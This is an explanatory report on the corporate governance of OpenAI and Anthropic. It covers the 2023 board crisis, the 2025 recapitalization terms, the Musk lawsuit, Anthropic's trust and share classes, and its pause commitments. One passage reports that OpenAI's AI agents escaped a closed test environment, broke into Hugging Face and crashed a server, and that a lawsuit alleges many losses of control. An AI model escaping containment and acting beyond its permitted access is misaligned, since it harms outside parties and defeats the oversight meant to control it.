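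The nonprofit's board ran OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, and investors had no votes. The board chose its own successors and owed its legal duty to the mission. The subsidiary's operating agreement warned investors that the mission came before their profits and that they should think of an investment as something like a donation. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The nonprofit kept any AGI for itself, so Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court if the directors breached their duty to the mission.

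### Five days in November 2023

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements. Two of the six were Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the chair. The other four, enough for a majority, were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and two outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. He resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

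On Saturday investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. A senior executive told employees that he had been fired over a breakdown in communication, not wrongdoing. The directors gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the firing put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

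Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

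The directors gave in late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that his conduct had not required his removal.

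### Why the votes lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and ignore the letter, and nobody amended a bylaw or bought a vote during those five days. But the right to run OpenAI was of little use without its staff, and California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and its license covered the models that OpenAI had already built. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and the rights to carry on.

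After the war, the managers who knew how to make Zeiss instruments moved Abbe's foundation to the West, whereas OpenAI's employees would have taken their knowledge to an investor. The directors could have kept the nonprofit intact, but it would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. That was a correct reading of the mission's text, but the employees had little reason to agree because their shares would have become worthless.

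The directors also made mistakes that a better-prepared board might have avoided. They had no permanent successor ready, had not sounded out Microsoft, and would not explain themselves to the people they needed to persuade. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the directors had published such details on the first day, more of the staff might have hesitated to back Altman. Employees and Microsoft would still have had a financial reason to support him, because the employees' share sale and Microsoft's investment both depended on the company's continued growth.

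### The plan to end nonprofit control

The next challenge to the mission lock was a proposal to change its legal text. Investors who joined in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

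In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run its own business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and a charity for health care, education and science. According to press reports, its stake would be worth about $30 billion.

Former employees, charities and Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and now ran a competitor, objected. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that the public would lose its claim on AGI and on the profits above the cap, and that the nonprofit could not sell control of the mission at any price because the nonprofit existed to hold that control.

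Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Either attorney general could sue to stop a nonprofit from giving up its assets for less than they were worth, and even a losing suit could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadline.

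On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was meeting all its legal obligations and would continue to do so. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its money given to other charities, complained that OpenAI was only keeping the status quo.

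The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The recapitalization removed the caps on returns and instead gave the foundation a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that this warrant rewards the foundation for favoring speed over caution.

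The foundation also lost its reserved right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI is weaker than it was in 2023 in one respect, because Microsoft gave up its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud supplier.

### The terms, clause by clause

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each agreed not to object, on conditions. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with 28 clauses. Delaware's statement of no objection has nearly the same terms but omits the clauses on OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in California.

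The table summarizes California's first 21 clauses, which contain the commitments. Its last column gives the verdicts of Not For Private Gain (2026), which checked each clause against the public record in September 2026. "Presumed" means the group saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI had complied.

| Clauses | What OpenAI agreed to | Verdict after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties | Compliant |
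| 2, 7 | Leave control with the foundation through Class N shares, and get its written approval for six kinds of decision | Compliant; approvals presumed |
| 3, 4 | Give the PBC the foundation's mission, and publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 | Compliant |
| 5, 6 | Hold foundation directors to the mission and the public, and use its assets for its charitable purpose | Presumed compliant |
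| 8 | Have PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9–11 | Keep the Safety and Security Committee in the foundation, under a chair who is not on the PBC's board, with power to halt a release | Compliant on halting releases; rest presumed |
| 12 | Keep reducing risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant |
| 13 | Give the foundation the PBC's staff, models and research free of charge, as its mission reasonably requires | Potentially noncompliant |
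| 14 | Have one more director who serves only on the foundation's board within a year | Undecided; OpenAI has since met it |
| 15, 16 | Have a mostly independent PBC board, with fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees | Potentially noncompliant; committees uncertain |
| 17, 18 | Publish a yearly report on the mission, and meet the attorney general's office regularly | Report not yet due; meetings presumed |
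| 19, 20 | Give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, a cut in its Class N rights, or a move out of California, and pay for the state's experts | Notice presumed compliant |
| 21 | Train directors who sit on both boards in their separate duties every year | Presumed compliant |

The most unusual term is clause 8, which bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' returns on safety or security questions, rather than letting them balance returns against the mission as usual. The rule is also in the PBC's charter, so it does not depend on the contract alone. Neither document defines a safety or security issue, so a board could classify lobbying against a safety law as a commercial matter and take returns into account.

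The foundation's committee also has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions, under a separate contract between the two. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's powers is public, so the public cannot tell whether the committee must approve every major release or merely has the option to step in. The attorney general has a right to see the contract.

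Most of the remaining clauses (22 to 28) concern the agreement itself. Disputes go to the state court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. The notice clauses are weaker. The attorney general gets notice of a proposed change 21 days before the foundation agrees to it, and that period does not begin if the notice omits material facts. But he cannot veto the change and would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

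### What the Class N shares do

The foundation's common shares are an investment worth billions, while its Class N shares carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. Bracy, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, considers this a risk that future shareholders should know about.

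Selling the stake might even strengthen the lock. Unlike Bosch's voting trust, OpenAI's foundation has wealth that depends on the company's share price. If the foundation moved its money into other investments, it could delay a risky model without making itself poorer.

The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter in ways that single out the foundation. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for one class of common stock. New investors therefore cannot dilute the foundation's control as they could dilute the founders' votes in the Larkwell example.

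Other shareholders can still remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. If the foundation votes its 26% of the common shares against a removal, the other holders need about 90% of their votes to reach two-thirds. If the foundation sold shares until it held only 5%, they would need about 70%. The foundation would choose the replacement, but the threat of removal might still make a director more cautious about defending the mission.

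The lock's clear weakness is that clause 2 lets the foundation's board give up the Class N shares. The board would probably have to notify California, since this would change who controls the PBC, but it would not need anyone's approval. The shares restrain investors and managers, but they restrain the foundation's own directors no more than charity law already does.

OpenAI may also have been willing to accept some of this without pressure from the attorneys general. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off an unwanted takeover, after Musk and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Voting rights that keep out hostile investors also protect the managers, especially when most of the people who exercise those rights sit with the managers on the PBC's board.

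### The first year

That overlap is the critics' main complaint. When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director who wasn't also on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline in clause 14, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board only. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors now sit on both boards, so when they vote on overseeing the PBC's directors, they are overseeing themselves.

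The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. It lists business ties between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's leaders have a personal interest. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These ties do not prove that anyone put private gain first. But under clause 15 the PBC's own board decides which of its directors are independent, so the rule's strictness depends on the directors it covers.

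The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. Not For Private Gain, which is about as critical of the company, rates OpenAI compliant on the mission. The agreement preserves the wording in the foundation's certificate of incorporation at the time of the restructuring, so cutting a word from an earlier mission statement did not breach it. Dissolving a team does not breach the agreement either, although it may be better evidence of the company's conduct than the mission statement is.

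Clause 8 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them was not necessary. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.

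Not For Private Gain doubts that directors who considered only the mission would have allowed this. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The foundation had hired grant-making staff but had no chief executive.

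OpenAI's best evidence that the committee has power in practice came from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, had held up others by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. The public does not know which models it delayed, or why. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had the committee oversee its investigation, slowed some training, promised new safeguards, and asked California's governor for stricter rules, including independent audits. Taylor's testimony was less helpful. He said that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organization, leaving out the job that the attorneys general insisted the nonprofit keep.

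On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the PBC and the foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. No court has ruled on these claims.

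The suit shows that the enforcer is willing to act against a company it reached an agreement with a year earlier. But Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, with or without a nonprofit parent. No attorney general has yet asked a court to decide whether the foundation's directors failed in their duty to the mission.

### Musk v. OpenAI

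Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and claimed he did so on condition that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. A gift made for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust that the donor may be able to enforce.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to stop the conversion if there was a trust, but that Musk would have no standing without one. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial, rejecting OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost the right to sue by donating through an intermediary (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With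 Musk*).

By then the restructuring had closed, so Musk asked the court to undo it, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding on May 18, 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal because the jury had never ruled on the merits.

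The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, or whether its early donations created a trust. The January ruling gives other donors some hope of reaching a trial if they can show that they attached conditions to a gift. The verdict shows that they could still easily lose, because a donor lacks proof at the first sign of drift from the mission and may miss the three-year limit while waiting for it. People who never gave OpenAI money, including nearly everyone the mission is supposed to benefit, can still get to court only through the attorneys general.

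Even so, the lawsuit made public information that the agreements had not. Kolter's account of the delayed releases, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and a list of Altman's investments all came out because a private party could demand evidence.

### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. Within days, 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation into its treatment of users and their data (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public," and the listing window has been pushed to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

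EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI now wants to raise no more than $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. A company that has trouble raising money is poorly placed to refuse investors' demands, so the months before the listing are risky for the lock. The foundation should be able to keep its Class N shares through a listing, and a change to their rights would require notice to both states. But as of September, OpenAI had not confirmed that the shares and the committee's contract would survive unchanged.

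A listing would also let shareholders with much smaller stakes sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's target valuation, the stake plaintiffs need would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. Some shareholders might sue to defend the mission, but far more are likely to complain that it is costing them money. Clause 8 protects directors on safety and security, but their other decisions remain open to challenge.

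### Text, control and conduct

In November 2023 the legal text of OpenAI's mission lock did not change, but control passed to new directors under pressure from people who had no votes. In 2025 OpenAI formally broke the original lock by removing the profit caps, the nonprofit's direct management of the business and the nonprofit's reserved right to AGI. The nonprofit kept formal control, but that control is narrower and is held mostly by people who are also directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC).

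The evidence on conduct is mixed, and much of it is secret. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control is "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to in 2023, and the delayed releases suggest that a committee can sometimes succeed when less is at stake. The continuation of the tests in July 2026 is better evidence for the critics, but without knowing what the committee was told, we can't tell whether it failed or the managers bypassed it.

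The attorneys general obtained terms that OpenAI's investors and staff would not have granted. They secured a safety committee that can stop a profitable product, a chair from outside the PBC's board, and a rule that forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns, none of which was in the December 2024 plan. Investors had made their money conditional on the conversion, and nearly all the staff had sided with Altman against the board, so neither group had any reason to ask for these terms. The nonprofit's stake also rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, although OpenAI's valuation had grown in the meantime.

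They had the most bargaining power before the restructuring closed, just as the founders of Ben & Jerry's did before their company was sold. Now they have to sue, and although a court can hold directors accountable for ignoring a danger, it cannot stop employees from signing another letter and leaving for a competitor if the committee halts a model that staff and investors badly want to sell.

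## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and founders who hold the votes

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. To protect its mission, Anthropic chose outside trustees who have no financial stake in the company and no seats on its board. At OpenAI, most of the people with this role also sit on the board they oversee. Anthropic planned for the trustees' power to start small and grow with the company.

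### The design of 2023

Anthropic is a PBC whose charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When it presented its plans for a trust in 2023, Anthropic said PBC status was not enough because directors may weigh the public's interests but answer only to shareholders. It expected AI to bring large harms and benefits to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over them. It therefore wanted some directors to be chosen by someone other than investors.

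During a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) may hold and which let it elect and remove certain directors. The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly carries out its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

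According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. It would gain the power to elect the third on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and became the chair, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as at Bosch, but none of the first five came from inside the company.

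Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events rather than ordinary business. Its example was making sure that managers check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market. The Class T shares also entitle the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including five days' notice under the charter before anyone transfers half of the voting power. The trust cannot veto such a deal, but its directors can try to stop it.

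### How shareholders could override the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design. It expected to make most changes with the consent of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

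Under the old charter, shareholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in two ways. Until one year after the final phase-in date, they needed either 75% of the voting power or simple majorities of both the founders' voting shares and certain groups of investors. After that, they needed either 85% of the voting power or 75% of the founders' voting shares plus investors' approval. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which checks the higher figures against the charter, appears to date the increase to November 2025.

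These rules protected the founders as much as the trust. If the founders held more than 15% of the votes, nobody could reach 85% without them, and the other route needed most of their shares. The charter also required approval from at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five, so any two directors elected by the trust could have blocked a change.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from October 2026, examined the charter then in force and found no clause that let shareholders override the trustees. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. The failsafe that lets shareholders end the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had also withheld a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can elect.

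Under the 2023 design, the trust agreement also lets the company enforce the trust in court, along with groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are largely the people the trust is supposed to restrain. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, but they probably have no comparable role with Anthropic.

### Slow use of an undisputed power

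The trustees were slow to use their powers. Two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and the trust did not replace them for many months.

The phase-in appears to have ended in November 2024, so the trust could have elected a majority of the board from then on, but its appointees did not make up a majority until April 2026. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the last of the four, joining Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and technology executive Jay Kreps.

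Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so the trust's working majority had lasted about a month.

This required no action by any investor or founder. Good directors without conflicts of interest may be hard to find, because so many companies now sell to Anthropic, buy from it or compete with it. Still, a trust whose power depends on a one-seat majority needs a replacement director ready.

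### The structure after the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company filed for a stock market listing on October 26. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading on Nasdaq began the next day.

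Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the same division of votes from the final prospectus.

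| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few limited matters | None |
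| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder resolutions. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a majority of that vote. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, and five colleagues. A majority of the members directs the single Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so any four can decide the outcome. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

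Class F shares prevent the dilution that defeated the founders of the imaginary company Larkwell. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares the company sells, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Investors lost the most. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected their own director. That seat is now one of the three that the founders can fill. The trust kept its four seats, though Zinner notes that one needs an additional approval. If that approval were refused or delayed, the trust could again be left with three directors out of six.

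The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, to sit on the committee.

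### Who can overrule the trust now

Outside investors cannot terminate the trust alone. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper which found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do so. Now all Class A shareholders voting together would have only 49.9% of the general vote, too little to pass even an ordinary resolution if the founders opposed it.

The founders cannot overrule the trust alone either, because Class F carries no vote on the four Class T directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can. The employees vote through Class E shares, which exist only for such protected matters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

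Suppose the four directors elected by the trust refuse to release a profitable model. Three founders agree with them, but the other four want it released, so those four control the Class F share. At the next annual meeting, they cast all 50.1% of the vote for their own candidates and win even though every public shareholder votes against them. But they win only the three seats they could already fill, so the board is still 4 to 3 against release.

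The four founders then try to end the trust's power, which requires the employees' votes. Suppose, for illustration, that 6,000 employees have one vote each and two-thirds must agree.

| Employees in favor | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% | Fails |
| 3,900 | 65% | Fails |
| 4,000 | 66.7% | Passes |
| 5,460 | 91% | Passes |

The last row gives the result if employees sided with the founders as strongly as OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023. At that level of support, the override would pass even if the rule required 85%.

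The trust would probably win a dispute that divided the staff, and probably lose one in which the staff backed the founders almost unanimously. OpenAI's board lost that second kind of dispute without any vote. Class E gives employees a formal way to use the power they already had because they can leave, but it does not add to that power. They can also use it to refuse the founders. But employees' jobs depend on the business, and many own ordinary shares or options, so they are not neutral judges of a decision to give up revenue.

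### What happens when the founders leave

The trust's position should improve with time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the Class F share will disappear once most co-founders have left. That will end the 50.1% voting block, and Class A shareholders will then fill the three general seats.

At that point the directors also divide into three groups with three-year terms, and one group is up for election each year. With seven seats, the largest group would probably have three, so someone who bought most of the shares could not replace a majority of the board at one meeting, even if the trust's four seats were open to a general vote, which they are not.

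Disagreement among the founders could weaken the block much sooner. If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders in proportion, according to Popular AI, so the public shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if one founder left and the other six split evenly over a resolution that 60% of Class A votes supported, Class F would add 30.06 points to the 29.94 from Class A, and the resolution would pass with 60%.

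Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T shares, and says this preserves flexibility if circumstances change. If someone who did not share the mission acquired them, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That duty offers weak protection, because a hostile holder could elect directors with their own idea of what benefits humanity.

### Suppliers without votes

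After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares. Their combined 28% carries no vote on general matters. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Class N shares generally become voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but this only spreads the 49.9% of the vote that Class A holders already share over more shares.

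Suppliers without votes can still have influence, as Microsoft showed at OpenAI. Zinner describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on its suppliers' financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the payments, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Zinner notes that no supplier is known to have used these rights to pressure the company.

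Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so a year at that rate would not quite cover that amount. The roughly $117 billion it raised in November gives it some room. But if the directors chose to stop training for a year, the company would still owe the money, regardless of the Class T provisions.

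### What scholars and critics say

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure is one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

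The paper in Fortune's report rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's, but describes Anthropic's tension between mission and investors as unresolved. The ranking is reasonable with respect to the guardians, because Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they oversee.

OpenAI's structure has the advantage in a safety emergency because its safety committee has an explicit right to halt a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, calls Anthropic's trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. According to Anthropic's filing, however, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can stop a decision only through the directors they elect, who have to use their own judgment. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Narasimhan and Liddell, but Frazier had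 seen no explicit rule that the managers must defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The three directors the trust had in place in October fit that description, since their careers were in entertainment, medicine, finance and government. They know how to run a board and might well stand up to a chief executive, but they would depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

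### The promise to pause

The charter's purpose is too broad for anyone to tell whether Anthropic has kept to it, since nearly any AI developer could claim to act responsibly. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific. In its first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. An outsider could, in principle, check whether it kept that promise.

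In February 2026, the month its dispute with the Pentagon became public, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers and make nobody safer. This is a serious argument, but it was just as strong in 2023. Anthropic dropped the commitments after its models had become much more capable, when the commitments were most likely to matter.

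The trust had a small formal role. Under the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trustees, who could advise against a change but not veto it. The directors the trust had elected could have voted the change down only with other directors' support, because Narasimhan did not join until April and the trust did not yet have four directors in place.

Nobody amended the public benefit in Anthropic's charter, and control of the company did not change hands, so the lock held by those two tests. The company's conduct is harder to assess, because removing a promise to pause is different from failing to pause when necessary. Still, the managers and the board were able to withdraw the safety promise that was easiest to verify through ordinary procedures. Making that promise as hard to amend as the trust would have made withdrawing it much harder.

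### A critical statement and a six-week delay

On November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called it "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and the organizers cited the February decision. Within a week, the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

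Anthropic's filing supports part of the accusation. By Mowshowitz's reading of it, using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The number of signatures is weaker evidence, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and they can hardly agree on what a safe company would do. The statement was aimed at the company, and the trustees had no formal part in it. If the trustees agreed with the criticism, they could replace directors or say so in public.

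The trustees already have one regular place to do that. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series, which would be more frequent than Delaware requires. In it, Anthropic assesses its progress toward five goals, among them solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trustees add a closing commentary of about two pages. This is an advantage over the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had to sue over their right to speak publicly. But the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment that the trustees comment on. Most of the goals describe the state of the world, so a reader cannot use them to check whether Anthropic kept a particular promise.

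On November 30, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

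In October, Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. The delay shows that it was willing to slow down a little, at some cost and shortly after raising about $81 billion from public investors. Those investors could not have stopped the delay, because the founders hold the general vote and the trust elects most of the board. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to worry about losing their seats.

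Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei announced the delay as chief executive and did not need the trust's consent. The trustees could have influenced the decision through advice or their directors, but the managers who chose the delay can end it in January.

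## Government pressure today: contracts, special shares and emergency powers

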